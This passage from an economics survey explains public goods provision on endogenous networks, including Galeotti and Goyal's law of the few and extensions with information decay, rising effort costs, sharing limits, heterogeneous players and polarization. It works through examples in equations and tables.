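A player benefits from their own output and, separately, from each collaboration. For example, two researchers might each work alone and also write papers together. Both partners value a collaboration equally, at h(x_i + x_j). Because of this symmetry, there is a single function, the *potential*, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when that player alone changes their choice. Galeotti and Goyal's payoffs lack this symmetry. In the pairs, the link gives Ben 0.7 units and Ana 0.3.

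In each period, one possible link or one person's output comes up for revision at random. The person concerned makes the best choice, taking everything else as given, including their own other choices. Kinateder and Merlino conclude that this process ends in a Nash equilibrium, which depends on the starting point and the order of revisions. That conclusion is too strong, because a person may be able to gain only by changing several things at once.

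Take ten people with f(y) = h(y) = ln(1 + y), c = 1/2 and k = 2. If nobody has a link and everyone produces 1, a single new link is worth only ln 3, or about 1.1, so nobody forms one. But someone who linked to all nine others and raised their output from 1 to 18 would gain about 2.7. The process has therefore stopped at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. It can also stop at a star or at a network in which everyone is linked.

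| Where the process can stop | Potential | Active players | Network contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 1.9 | 10 | 0 |
| Star whose spokes pay for the links | 4.7 | 10 | 1 |
| Everyone linked | 21.0 | 10 | 9 or 10 |

Kinateder and Merlino then add random shocks to payoffs, so that people sometimes make choices that would otherwise be mistakes. The process no longer gets stuck, and in the long run the probability density of a state is proportional to exp(P/σ²), where P is its potential and σ measures the size of the shocks. When shocks are small, states with a high potential are much more likely, which in this example favours the network with the most contributors.

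They assume that the first bit of a person's own output is worth more than it costs (f′(0) > c) and that other people's output does not replace it, so everybody is active in every equilibrium of their game. Links even raise output, because a person's work then benefits more collaborations. The law of the few therefore fails for active players.

It also fails for network contributors in large groups if a collaboration can be worth more than k. In that case, h(x̂) exceeds k for some large enough output x̂. A player with u missing links could raise their output to x̂ and form all of them, for a gain of at least u(h(x̂) − k) − cx̂. This is positive once u is large enough, so in a Nash equilibrium each player can lack only a limited number of links, however large the group. People who receive no links have none with each other, so their number is also limited, and the share of network contributors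 tends to one as the group grows.

In Galeotti and Goyal's game, the outcome depends on what people can revise at once. Suppose nobody has produced anything and people take turns, each choosing their output and links together. The first person produces ŷ and each later person pays for a link to the first, so the network is a star once everyone has had a turn.

If people can change only their output or one link at a time, they may never form the star. In the logarithmic example with a link cost of 0.45, suppose everyone starts with no links and produces 1. A link to a neighbour is worth ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41, to someone who keeps producing, so nobody forms one. Forming a link and stopping production in the same move would save 0.05, but the process does not allow this, so everybody stays active.

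## Second-hand information, rising effort costs and limits on sharing

So far, Ana has passed on only what she found out herself, every shop visit has cost her the same, and she has answered everyone who asked. All three assumptions help keep the number of active players small. Most of a large group may be active in equilibrium if information travels further than one link, if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, or if a person can help only a few others.

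### Information that passes through other people

People often repeat what they have heard. To allow for this, Galeotti and Goyal define the distance between two players as the smallest number of links that joins them, and let a fraction a_l of a player's output reach someone l links away. Player i's payoff becomes

$$\Pi_i = f\Big(x_i + \sum_{l \ge 1} a_l \sum_{j \in N_i^l} x_j\Big) - c\,x_i - \eta_i k,$$

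where N_i^l is the set of players at distance l from i. The fractions lie between 0 and 1 and never rise with distance. The basic model is the case in which a_1 = 1 and all the others are zero.

At the opposite extreme, nothing is lost on the way, so that every fraction is 1. Economists call this *frictionless flow*. Everyone in a connected network then has access to the same total, however the links run. Galeotti and Goyal show that if k is below cŷ, the Nash equilibria are exactly the arrangements that meet the following conditions:

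- Total output is ŷ.
- The network connects everybody and has no link to spare, so it has n − 1 links.
- Each link brings the person who pays for it at least k/c that they would not otherwise get.

The last condition weakens a step in the proof of the law of the few. When information travels only one step, anyone who receives a link must produce more than k/c. When it travels further, it is enough that k/c flows through them, so someone who produces nothing can be worth linking to. Galeotti and Goyal call such a go-between a *connector*.

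Suppose 100 players have the logarithmic benefits used earlier, with c = 1/2 and ŷ = 1, and a link costs 0.1. Dora produces nothing. The other 99 each produce 1/99 and form a link to her, which gives each of them access to the other 98/99 of a unit. Producing that much themselves would cost each of them about 0.49, compared with 0.1 for the link. This is a Nash equilibrium in which 99% of the players are active. The star with one producer is also a Nash equilibrium, as before.

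Who pays for the links makes a difference to how many people can produce. If the connector pays for a link to each of M equal producers, each link must bring in at least k/c, so M can be at most cŷ/k, which is five in the example. If the producers pay for links to the connector, each of them gets the output of the other M − 1, and this must be worth the price:

$$\frac{M-1}{M}\,\hat{y} \ge \frac{k}{c}.$$

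The condition sets a minimum number of producers, not a maximum, and the minimum rises with the link cost. With k = 0.1, two producers are enough. With k = 0.45, at least ten are needed, so a star of this kind needs at least eleven people. A star around a pure connector is an equilibrium only in large groups, while a star around a single producer is an equilibrium in groups of any size. Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2019) studied this contrast in the laboratory in *Connectors and Influencers*.

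Requiring equilibria to be strict does not help to choose between these outcomes. Ben, who pays for a link to Dora, could link to Carl instead and still hear everything, because Carl is linked to Dora. In general, a link can be part of a strict equilibrium under frictionless flow only if it leads to someone with no other links. The only network that meets this condition is a star whose hub pays for every link. Each spoke must then produce more than k/c, so there must be fewer than cŷ/k spokes. In the example, groups of six or more have no strict equilibrium, so a law of the few for strict equilibria would be vacuously true.

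If Ana's effort cost is even slightly lower than everyone else's, she raises the total until the others stop producing, as she did with Ben in the pairs. Because everyone now has access to the same total, she is the only active player, however large the group.

Galeotti and Goyal add a second difference by making links to Dora cost slightly less than links to anyone else. In the only strict equilibrium, Dora links to Ana and everyone else links to Dora. Ana and Dora are the two network contributors, and only Ana produces anything.

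### When information fades along the way

A star with one producer is no longer an equilibrium if some of the hub's output is lost on the first link. Suppose that only 90% of what a player produces reaches each neighbour and that nothing travels further than one link. If the hub produces 1, each spoke receives 0.9 and wants to produce the missing 0.1.

Under one-way flow, this is a strict equilibrium at a link cost of 0.1. The hub receives nothing from the spokes, so it has no reason to change, and no one gains by linking to a spoke, because the 0.1 units it would provide are not worth the link cost. In a group of 1,000, everyone is active, but only the hub is a network contributor.

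Under two-way flow, the hub also receives information from the spokes. With 99 spokes, it would receive about 8.9 units and stop producing, so the spokes would have no reason to link to it. But if second-hand information also flows, the spokes would still have a reason to link, because the hub passes on what the other spokes produce.

Suppose, then, that the hub produces nothing and each of the n − 1 spokes produces x. A spoke has its own output and a fraction a_2 of what the other n − 2 spokes produce. These must add up to ŷ, so

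$$x = \frac{\hat{y}}{1 + a_2(n-2)}.$$

According to Galeotti and Goyal, this is an equilibrium in large enough groups if a_1 < 1 and a_2 > a_3. Checking each player's alternatives in turn shows that these conditions leave one gap.

The hub receives a_1(n − 1)x and produces nothing only if this is at least ŷ. In a large group, the amount it receives is close to (a_1/a_2)ŷ. If a_1 is greater than a_2, the hub receives more than ŷ once the group is large enough. If the two fractions are equal and below 1, it always receives slightly less than ŷ and produces a little itself. So a_1 must also be greater than a_2.

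A spoke could link to another spoke instead of the hub. It would then get that spoke's output directly, but the other spokes' output would reach it in three steps instead of two, which is worse in a large group because a_2 > a_3. A spoke could also add links to other spokes, but each of them produces so little in a large group that no such link is worth k. Finally, a spoke could drop its link and produce ŷ alone, which costs more if k < cŷ and the group is large enough. Each of these changes leaves the spoke strictly worse off, so the star is a strict equilibrium in large groups if a_1 > a_2 > a_3.

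The following figures are for the logarithmic example with a link cost of 0.1, where 90% of the information remains after one step, 50% after two and 25% after three.

| Players | Output of each spoke | Total output | Active players | Network contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 99 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 2.00 | 9,999 | 1 |

The share of active players tends to one, and the share of network contributors tends to zero. The hub, on whom everybody relies, is the only player who produces nothing. With 100 players, the hub's payoff is 1.02 and each spoke's is 0.58, whereas a hub that produced everything would be worse off than its spokes.

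Total output tends to ŷ/a_2, which is 2 here, because a spoke gets only half the benefit of what the others produce. If first-hand information arrived in full (a_1 = 1), the star with one producer would also be a strict equilibrium. The same group of 100 could then have either one active player or 99, with costs and tastes unchanged.

### When effort gets dearer

With a constant cost per unit, one person can produce ŷ at the same total cost as ten people sharing the work. A constant unit cost is less plausible if shop visits and calls take time from the same evening, and each extra hour is harder to spare than the last. A fixed budget is a stricter form of this constraint. Galeotti and Goyal model the rising cost with a function C(z), where z = x_i + η_i k is the total a player puts into effort and links. The marginal cost starts at zero and rises with z. They combine this cost function with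 frictionless flow.

In their example, f(y) = ln(1 + y), C(z) = z²/2 and k = 0.1. The cost of one more unit is then simply z. If total output is Y, one more unit is worth 1/(1 + Y) to everybody, so all active players choose the same z. In a star whose spokes pay for the links, the hub spends its whole z on effort, while each spoke spends 0.1 on a link and the rest on effort. The hub therefore produces exactly 0.1 more than each spoke. Writing h for the hub's output, total output is Y = nh − 0.1(n − 1), and the condition h = 1/(1 + Y) becomes

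$$n h^2 + \big[1 - 0.1(n-1)\big]h = 1.$$

| Players | Hub's output | Output of each spoke | Total output | Hub's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.420 | 0.320 | 1.38 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.391 | 0.291 | 1.56 | 25% |
| 6 | 0.369 | 0.269 | 1.71 | 22% |
| 100 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 5.50 | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.101 | 0.001 | 8.91 | 1.1% |

The draft gives totals of 1.38, 1.55 and 1.66 for the groups of four, five and six. The last total is too low because the draft truncates outputs to two decimal places before adding them.

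Everyone is active in each of these stars. A spoke has already put 0.1 into its link, so its next unit costs at least 0.1. It produces something as long as the value of one more unit, 1/(1 + Y), exceeds 0.1, which holds while total output Y is below 9. As the group grows, total output approaches 9 from below and each spoke's output shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The hub's output falls only to 0.1, so its share of the total settles at about 1.1% (0.1/9).

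Everyone has the same access and the same z, and therefore the same payoff, so the hub of this star is no worse off than the spokes.

More than half of the players are active in every equilibrium of this example, although Galeotti and Goyal do not find every equilibrium of the model. An equilibrium network with any links connects all players with exactly n − 1 links. Players who pay for no links are always active, because their first bit of effort costs almost nothing. As long as total output is below 9, players who pay for one link are active too. Only players who pay for two or more links can then be inactive, and because there are only n − 1 links in all, the players who pay for none outnumber them.

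Total output can't reach 9 in equilibrium. If it did, only people who paid for no links would produce, and each would produce at most 0.1. That would take at least 90 producers, so some people would have to pay for several links. At least one of those links would bring in only one producer's output, which is worth about 0.01, while dropping the link would save at least 0.015.

The cost of a link now affects total output, unlike in strict equilibria with constant effort costs. In a group of four, total output in the star falls from 1.38 to 1.29 to 1.21 as the link cost k rises from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.2. In very large groups, total output approaches 1/k − 1, so doubling k from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the limit from 9 to 4.

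Production also depends on who pays for the links. Galeotti and Goyal show that, in any equilibrium with links, people who pay for more links produce less. If the hub of the four-person star pays for all three links at 0.1 each, it produces 0.12 and each spoke produces 0.42, but the total is still 1.38. At a link cost of 0.2, the hub puts so much into its links that it produces nothing. Each spoke produces 0.43, and the total is 1.30, more than the 1.21 in the star whose spokes pay.

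Small differences between people are less disruptive here than under constant costs, at least in groups of moderate size. In the star with 100 players, a spoke would stop producing only if its costs were about 54% higher than everyone else's. With 10,000 players, a difference of about 1% would be enough, because each spoke produces so little. In very large groups, the result that everybody is active therefore depends on people being almost identical.

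### When a contributor can serve only a few others

Suppose Ana has time to answer only four callers. In a town of 1,000 buyers where everybody either visits shops or hears from someone who does, at least 200 people must then visit shops. The counting argument for fixed networks gives the general bound, with a limit on sharing in place of a limit on the number of neighbours. If each of m contributors can serve at most q others and everyone must be served, then

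$$\frac{m}{n} \ge \frac{1}{q+1}.$$

This bound does not depend on costs, tastes or what people know about each other. The share of active players can vanish only if q grows without limit as the group grows. That assumption may be reasonable for a web page that anyone can read, but not for a colleague who answers questions in person.

The bound leaves open how many people contribute in equilibrium. *Netflix Games* (Gerke, Gutin and colleagues, 2019) studies this question on networks that are fixed in advance. Each person decides whether to buy a good, such as a streaming account, and which neighbours to share it with. Each person needs access to only one account, so this is a best-shot game. Sharing costs nothing, and a buyer must share with as many neighbours as the limit allows.

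In an equilibrium, no buyer receives the good from another buyer, and everyone else receives it from at least one buyer. Gerke and colleagues prove that every network has such an equilibrium, whatever the limits on sharing. Here the giver chooses the receiver, so the person chosen is a beneficiary. The count of network contributors has no direct equivalent because it relies on receivers choosing whom to link to.

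In a five-person star, a limit on sharing can remove one of the two equilibria. If a buyer can share with four others, either the hub buys alone or the four spokes do, as without a limit. If the limit is one, two or three, the only equilibrium is the one in which the four spokes buy. A hub that bought could not share with all four spokes, so at least one spoke would have to buy too. That spoke's only neighbour is the hub, so it would share with the hub, who would then have no reason to buy.

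A higher limit does not always reduce the number of contributors. In another example from *Netflix Games*, Isabella and John know each other, and each have three other friends who know nobody else. All eight are going to a restaurant and prefer a lift to driving. The limit is the number of passenger seats in each car.

| Passenger seats per car | Fewest drivers in an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
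| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 |

With three seats, Isabella and John can each drive their own three friends. With four seats, each would also have to offer the other a lift, so they can't both drive. If only Isabella drives, John's three friends must drive themselves.

The effect grows with the number of friends. If Isabella and John have 99 friends each, at least 198 of the 200 people drive when each vehicle has 98 seats, at least two when it has 99 seats, and at least 100 when it has 100 seats. The smallest possible share of active players therefore falls from 99% to 1% and then rises to 50%. This rise depends on the rule that drivers must fill every seat they can, since Isabella and John would otherwise leave the hundredth seat empty.

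If everyone knows everyone else, the number of contributors can be anything from the bound, n/(q + 1) rounded up, to n − q. At the upper end, all the contributors share with the same q people. In a group of 1,000 with a sharing limit of q = 4, between 200 and 996 people can be active. Contributors don't care whom they share with, so nothing in the model gives them a reason to avoid the wasteful upper end.

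Gerke and colleagues also ask which equilibria survive a small disturbance when people can choose different whole-number amounts and all readjust at the same time, without changing whom they share with. Suppose Ben gets everything from Ana and has named her as someone he would share with. If Ana produces one unit too few, Ben makes up the shortfall in the next round, just as Ana returns to her old output. Ana then cuts back again in response to Ben's unit while Ben stops producing, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

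If Ben has two suppliers, each of whom produces all he wants, he does not need to react, and the disturbance dies out. With such reciprocal naming, stability requires each free rider to have at least two suppliers. The m contributors must then fill at least 2(n − m) places, which raises their minimum share of the group from 1/(q + 1) to 2/(q + 2). With a limit of four, the minimum rises from a fifth to a third.

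Sometimes people can share in only one direction. Suppose Ana can offer a lift only to Ben, Ben only to Carl, and Carl only to Ana. If Ana drives, Ben does not, so Carl must, and then Ana does not need to. No equilibrium exists unless people choose at random. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues, 2025) shows that if going without a lift costs 1 and driving costs c, everyone driving with probability 1 − c is an equilibrium.

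The same holds on a one-way ring of any length, so the expected share of drivers does not fall as the group grows. It is 80% when c = 0.2 and 20% when c = 0.8. The second figure can be below the bound of one half for q = 1 because the bound assumes that everyone is served, and when c = 0.8, 64% of people on average neither drive nor get a lift.

Deligkas and colleagues also compare the number of buyers in equilibria without random choices with the smallest number who could serve everybody. The worst equilibrium can have up to q + 1 times as many buyers as this minimum. Even the best can have about q times as many on some networks, so the potential waste grows with the limit on sharing.

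### When sharing costs the contributor

In all these models, a contributor loses nothing by serving one more person. Solimine and Boosey (2022), in *Resource Sharing on Endogenous Networks*, study a game in which a contributor loses more by sharing with more people. Players decide how many tokens to contribute and whom to share them with. In the version they tested, each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens, which the contributor and the chosen recipients split equally. A contributor who shares with one person gets 0.8 back and so loses 0.2 per token. With three recipients, the contributor gets 0.4 back and loses 0.6.

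Contributing is therefore never worthwhile for someone who cares only about their own tokens, and in the unique Nash equilibrium nobody contributes or shares. The share of active players and the amount of the good are both zero in a group of any size. The group would do best if everyone contributed everything and shared it with at least one other person. In a group of four with 20 tokens each, this would raise the average payoff from 20 to 32.

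People did share when Solimine and Boosey had 184 students play the game in fixed groups of four. For 15 rounds, players learned only their own payoffs. In another 15 rounds, players in 28 of the 46 groups also learned how much each other member had given them, while the other 18 groups continued as before. This information does not change the equilibrium, but it substantially increased contributions and the number of links. Contributions still declined over the rounds, at about the same rate with or without it.

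## Players who differ in cost or taste

When all players are identical, the share of active players and the share of network contributors both vanish in large groups. If players differ slightly, everyone can be active however large the group, while one person receives all the links. In that case, only the share of network contributors vanishes.

### One player with a slightly lower effort cost

Suppose Ana can produce the good at a cost of 0.49 per unit, and nine other people can each produce it at 0.50. Benefits are logarithmic, as before, and a link costs 0.1. If everyone worked alone, Ana would produce ŷ₁ = 1/0.49 − 1 ≈ 1.041 units and each of the others would produce ŷ = 1.

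If all ten had the same cost, the core could have up to four members. Galeotti and Goyal prove that a cost advantage of any size leaves only stars with Ana as the hub, provided that

$$k < f(\hat{y}_1) - f(\hat{y}) + c\hat{y}.$$

The right-hand side is what one of the others gains by getting ŷ₁ from Ana instead of producing ŷ alone. Here it is about 0.52.

Goyal explains why there can be no second hub. Suppose somebody pays for a link to Ben, who has the ordinary cost. As with identical players, everyone else should link to him too. Ben would then have access to everything the group produces, which is at least ŷ₁ because Ana never settles for less. But Ben is active, so his access must be exactly ŷ, which is lower. (Galeotti and Goyal deal separately with people who produce too little to want this link.)

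Two strict equilibria remain. In one, Ana produces ŷ₁ and the spokes produce nothing. In the other, Ana produces x₁, a little less than ŷ, and each spoke adds a small amount x. Ana hears from all n − 1 spokes, while each spoke hears only from Ana, so

$$x_1 + (n-1)x = \hat{y}_1 \quad\text{and}\quad x_1 + x = \hat{y}.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$x = \frac{\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}}{n-2}.$$

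With ten people, each spoke produces about 0.005 and Ana about 0.995. The spokes' contributions add up to 0.046, which brings Ana's total to the 1.041 she wants. Despite her lower cost, she ends up with a payoff of 0.23, compared with 0.59 for each spoke. She would have had the highest payoff if everybody had worked alone.

| Players | Output of each spoke | Active share | Share of network contributors |
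|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.00042 | 100% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.000004 | 100% | 0.01% |

A 2% difference in one person's cost therefore makes the law of the few fail for active players, though it still holds for network contributors. Ana produces about 96% of the total in every row, so the number of active players does not reflect how much everybody relies on her.

The all-active star depends on the spokes being almost exactly alike. Suppose their stand-alone amounts are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, which corresponds to costs between 0.50 and about 0.53. Then only the spokes who want more than Ana produces add anything. The star has 5 active players out of 10, 11 out of 100, and 92 out of 10,000. The number of active players still grows without limit, but only about as fast as the square root of the group's size, so their share tends to zero.

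A cost difference can also make a star more robust. With identical players, the spokes of a one-producer star start producing as soon as any of the hub's information is lost. But when Ana, the hub, produces 1.041 and the spokes want only 1, they start only if more than 3.9% is lost. Kinateder and Merlino show more generally that, when players differ, a strict equilibrium network survives a small enough loss of information, a small enough flow of second-hand information and small differences in link costs.

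### What a link is worth to different people

In *Public Goods in Endogenous Networks*, Kinateder and Merlino let every player differ from every other, either in effort cost or in how much they value the good. Either way, some players want more of the good than others when alone, but the two kinds of difference have opposite effects on who gains most from a link.

Suppose player i already gets y from others and considers a link to someone who produces x_z. Without the link, i would produce x_i, and with it x′. The gain from the link, before paying for it, is

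$$G_i = f_i(x' + x_z + y) - f_i(x_i + y) + c_i(x_i - x').$$

The player forms the link if this gain exceeds k. If the player would still produce something after linking, their total access stays at the stand-alone amount and their own output falls by x_z, so the gain is c_i x_z.

When only costs differ, people with high costs gain more from a link. A link to someone who produces 0.5 saves 0.30 for a person with a unit cost of 0.6, but 0.415 for a person with a unit cost of 0.83. If the link costs 0.35, only the second person wants it. People with low costs therefore have less reason to link to each other.

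When only tastes differ, a link saves the same cost for everyone who would still produce. Those who would stop producing gain less, because they receive more than they would have been willing to produce. The people who value the good most therefore gain at least as much from a link as anyone else.

### Layers when costs differ

Whether players differ in cost or taste, the active players can't all be linked to each other. If they were, they would all have access to the same total, but each active player must have access to exactly their own stand-alone amount, and these amounts differ. So the network can't have the shape that Galeotti and Goyal found for identical players unless it is a star.

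Kinateder and Merlino prove that when costs differ, the connected active players form layers in any strict equilibrium with links. Players in the same layer have no links with each other, but each is linked to every player in every other layer. Players with lower costs produce more and belong to higher layers, which have fewer members.

One of their examples has eight players, benefits of 2√y and a link cost of 0.33.

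| Players | Cost per unit | Output of each | Pay for links to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.695 | 0.48 | Nobody |
| 2 and 3 | 0.774–0.775 | 0.40–0.41 | Player 1 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.831–0.835 | 0.15–0.16 | Players 1, 2 and 3 |

(The published table gives player 1's output as 0.447, but the stand-alone amounts require 0.477.)

Player 2 saves 0.37 by linking to player 1 but would save only 0.31 by linking to player 3, so players 2 and 3 remain unlinked. Players 4 to 8, whose costs are higher, each save at least 0.333 by linking to player 3, just enough to cover the cost of the link. All eight players are active, but only three are network contributors.

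When some players are inactive, the number of links no longer follows the order of the layers. In another eight-player example, with a link cost of 0.6, four players produce and the four with the highest production costs do not. Each inactive player links to the two largest producers. The third- and fourth-largest producers have only one link each, although they have lower costs than the inactive players and make about 0.61 each. A player's number of links therefore does not reliably show how good they are at producing.

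### A linked core when tastes differ

If everyone has the same effort cost, any two people who each produce more than k/c must share a link, as they do when players are identical. The largest producers therefore form a core. Core members want different total amounts, but each gets what the others in the core produce, so the difference in their totals must come from people outside the core.

In Kinateder and Merlino's example, each unit of effort costs 0.3, each link costs 0.65, and player i's benefit is b_i√y, where b_i is higher for players with a stronger taste for the good.

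| Player | Stand-alone amount | Output | Core members the player has links with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.50 | 2.30 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 8.55 | 2.26 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 7.90 | 2.19 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 7.35 | 0.60 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 7.30 | 0.55 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 6 | 5.21 | 0.65 | 1, 2 |
| 7 | 3.25 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.20 | None |

(The published table has 2.16 for player 3, which would make a link to that player worth slightly less than its price.)

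Player 1 wants 0.95 more than player 2, and player 7 supplies exactly this amount by linking only to player 1. Similarly, player 2 wants 0.65 more than player 3, and player 6 supplies this difference. The outsiders' links are nested, so anyone who links to player 3 also links to players 1 and 2, and anyone who links to player 2 also links to player 1.

Player 8 stays alone because a link to player 1 would be worth about 0.637 to this player, slightly less than the 0.65 it costs. So player 8 produces 1.2 units, twice as much as player 4, although nobody else uses them. Again, all eight players are active and three are network contributors.

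The kind of difference also determines which people benefit most from the network. Suppose the hub of a star has an effort cost of 0.6 and produces 2.78, and each link costs 0.6. People with effort costs of 0.8 and 0.9 would get payoffs of 1.25 and 1.11 working alone. As inactive spokes, both get 2.73, so the gap between them disappears.

Suppose players have the tastes in the table, player 1 produces all 9.5 units, and everybody else links to player 1 for 0.65. The gap between players 2 and 8 then grows from about 2.2 to 3.4, because player 2 benefits more from the same information. Kinateder and Merlino prove that in large societies, among people who receive no links, networks do not widen payoff gaps caused by costs or narrow those caused by tastes. Differences in wealth can also affect how much people want, but modeling them requires budgets.

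### Which players the large-group result counts

Kinateder and Merlino's result for large groups covers differences in either cost or taste. It holds fixed the cost and benefits of player 1, who has the highest stand-alone amount, ŷ₁. As the group grows, two shares tend to zero in strict equilibrium:

- the share of players who belong to the connected part of the network and produce at least ε, for any fixed ε above zero
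- the share of players who receive at least one link, who are the network contributors

Neither is the count of active players in Galeotti and Goyal's theorem. The first leaves out people who produce less than ε, as well as anyone with no links, no matter how much that person produces.

The main step of the proof uses player 1's access. In a network with links, anyone who pays for a link also has one with player 1. If player 1 is active, the output of player 1 and all of player 1's neighbours adds up to exactly ŷ₁. If m of them produce at least ε each, then mε cannot exceed ŷ₁, so

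$$m \le \frac{\hat{y}_1}{\varepsilon}.$$

This limit does not depend on n. In the all-active star with ε = 0.001, every player counts in groups of up to 42 people. In larger groups, each spoke produces less than 0.001, so only Ana counts.

When only tastes differ, the bound on the number of network contributors is simple. Each must produce more than k/c, and they are all linked to each other, so their combined output is at most ŷ₁. There are therefore fewer than cŷ₁/k of them, which is the earlier ceiling with the highest stand-alone amount in place of the common one. With the numbers in the table, the ceiling is 4.4, so there can be at most four.

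When costs differ, some network contributors may have no link with player 1 because they are in player 1's layer. But anyone who pays for a link to the least productive network contributor also has links with all the more productive ones. If this person is active, their stand-alone amount limits how many such links they can have. If they are inactive, each further link adds less than the one before, until another link is not worth its cost k.

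Kinateder and Merlino conclude that in large societies, most people outside a small group either only free ride or produce almost nothing. This holds for people in the connected part of the network, but not necessarily for the whole society. Suppose a town has 1,000 people with the benefits and effort cost from the taste example, and a link costs 2. On their own, one person wants 9.5 units, another wants 8.55, and the remaining 998 want about 1.2 each, with slight differences.

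A link to the person who produces 9.5 is worth 2.84 to the second person but only 1.67 to each of the others. The second person forms the link and stops producing, while the others form no links and produce about 1.2 units each. In this strict equilibrium, 999 of the 1,000 people are active, but only one of them is a network contributor, and that person produces less than 1% of the town's output.

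A vanishing share of network contributors can therefore mean either that most people rely on a few others or that almost nobody relies on anybody. To tell these cases apart, one must also know how many people form links.

### When people can pay for part of a link

People like player 8 stay alone because they must pay for a whole link or none. In *Local Public Goods with Weighted Link Formation*, Kinateder and Merlino let people with different tastes pay for part of a link. They study sociable equilibria, in which people who are indifferent about linking choose to link.

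One example has seven players, an effort cost of 1 and a full link cost of 0.3. Two players who would each want 1 unit if alone form the core and produce 0.35 each. Three who would want 0.8 link fully to both core members and produce 0.1 each. The other two, who would want 0.49 and 0.09, produce nothing.

A full link to a core member costs 0.3 but would be worth only about 0.265 to the seventh person, who would therefore stay alone if partial links were not allowed. But information costs only 0.3/0.35, or about 0.86, per unit through a link, compared with 1 per unit to produce. The seventh person therefore pays for 35% of one link and gets 0.1225 units, more than they would have produced alone.

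No one is isolated in such an equilibrium if k is at most cŷ₁. Active people outside the core link fully to every core member, and only inactive people use partial links. Only people with the highest stand-alone amount can belong to the core, so the number of such people limits its size, as does cŷ₁/k. If one person wants more than everyone else, that person is the only network contributor.

The whole group now produces exactly ŷ₁, so at most ŷ₁/ε members can produce ε or more. In the town of 1,000, by contrast, isolated people together produced more than a thousand units. The number of active players still has no fixed upper limit, because all the spokes of a star can add small amounts.

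The result does require a very small link to have a correspondingly small cost. If every link has a fixed cost, some people may again stay isolated. One-way flow changes who can be in the core. In an example with the same costs, two people who each want 0.8 produce 0.4 each and link to each other. Two others, who each want 1, link to both of them and produce 0.2 each. The people who want the good most are outside the core, and nobody else uses what they produce.

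### Two kinds of content and a spectrum of tastes

In all these models, everyone uses the same good. Allmis and Merlino (2026), in *A Model of Polarization on Social Media*, consider two kinds of content, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news. A person's taste t lies between 0 and 1, and information flows one way, to the person who follows. If X and Y are the total amounts of each kind that a person has access to, the payoff is

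$$U_i = t_i f(X_i) + (1-t_i) f(Y_i) - c(x_i+y_i) - \eta_i k.$$

A person can produce either kind or both at the same unit cost. Following someone gives access to both kinds that this person produces.

A simple case shows how tastes limit a person's following. Let f(z) = 2√z and c = 1. A person with taste t who acts alone would produce t² units of the first kind and (1 − t)² of the second. Total production is therefore one unit for someone at either end of the spectrum (t = 0 or t = 1) and half a unit for someone in the middle (t = 1/2).

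Suppose Ana has taste t = 0 and produces one unit of the second kind. A person with taste t who follows her saves (1 − t)² in effort costs and gets an extra 2t(1 − t) in benefits, for a total gain of 1 − t². If a link costs 0.9, only people with t below about 0.32 follow her. By symmetry, Ben, at t = 1, attracts people with t above about 0.68. People in between produce for themselves, and nobody follows them because producing everything they make would cost less than a link. This is an equilibrium with two network contributors in a group of any size.

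Allmis and Merlino prove that the share of network contributors tends to zero in every equilibrium of a large society whose tastes cover the whole spectrum. In the first of the two types of equilibrium they distinguish, the only network contributors are two people who are linked to each other. For example, with logarithmic benefits, c = 1 and k = 0.4, people at 0.3 and 0.7 can specialize in one kind each and follow each other.

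In the second type, network contributors follow nobody. Each must produce content that would cost more than k to make, or nobody would follow them. If their number kept growing, two of them would eventually have almost the same taste. One could then follow the other, get almost everything they wanted for k, and stop producing most of it themselves. Each contributor therefore needs followers of similar taste, and these followings cannot overlap too much, so only a limited number of contributors fit on the spectrum of tastes.

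The limit here comes from the range of tastes, as Allmis and Merlino note, whereas in Galeotti and Goyal's model it comes from how much of the good each person wants. The proof does not cover how many people produce content for their own use.

In the example with Ana and Ben, almost nobody free rides completely. Ana's followers get no content of the first kind from her, so each of them produces t² units of it. With tastes spread evenly, about 37% of people are isolated and produce at least half a unit each. However large the group becomes, everyone is active and 80% produce at least 0.01 units. People who are not isolated and produce at least that much make up 43% of the group.

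Kinateder and Merlino's first count therefore does not vanish here. Under two-way flow with one good, the outsiders' output reaches player 1, who would stop producing if that output became too large. Under one-way flow, Ana's followers can produce as much as they like without affecting her. The law of the few then holds only for network contributors.

Lower link costs can also change who these contributors are. In another example, Allmis and Merlino compare the equilibria with the highest total payoff at two link costs. At 0.677, many people follow one contributor with moderate tastes. At 0.676, it becomes worthwhile for that person to follow people with extreme tastes, and he or she is no longer a network contributor.

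The moderate contributor's followers turn to people with more extreme tastes. Total payoff falls from 4.35 to 4.32, and an index of how much people's content differs rises from 19,923 to 51,266. The share of network contributors is close to zero at both link costs, but the moderate contributor's former followers end up with content that suits them less.

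## Income effects when the good reaches everyone

In Galeotti and Goyal's basic model, the amount of information Ana wants depends on her costs and tastes, but not on how rich she is. People with more to spend usually want more of most things, including public goods such as a park or a radio station. This tendency, called an *income effect*, can make the share of contributors vanish even when nobody needs a link to benefit.

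In the simplest case, the good reaches everyone for free. Kinateder and Merlino cover this case by setting the cost of links to zero in their budget model.

### Dividing a budget

The standard model comes from Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*. Each person i divides wealth w_i between private consumption x_i and a gift g_i to the public good. Everyone benefits from the total of all gifts, G. If the others give G₋ᵢ in total, person i's budget can be written as

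$$x_i + G = w_i + G_{-i}, \qquad G \ge G_{-i}.$$

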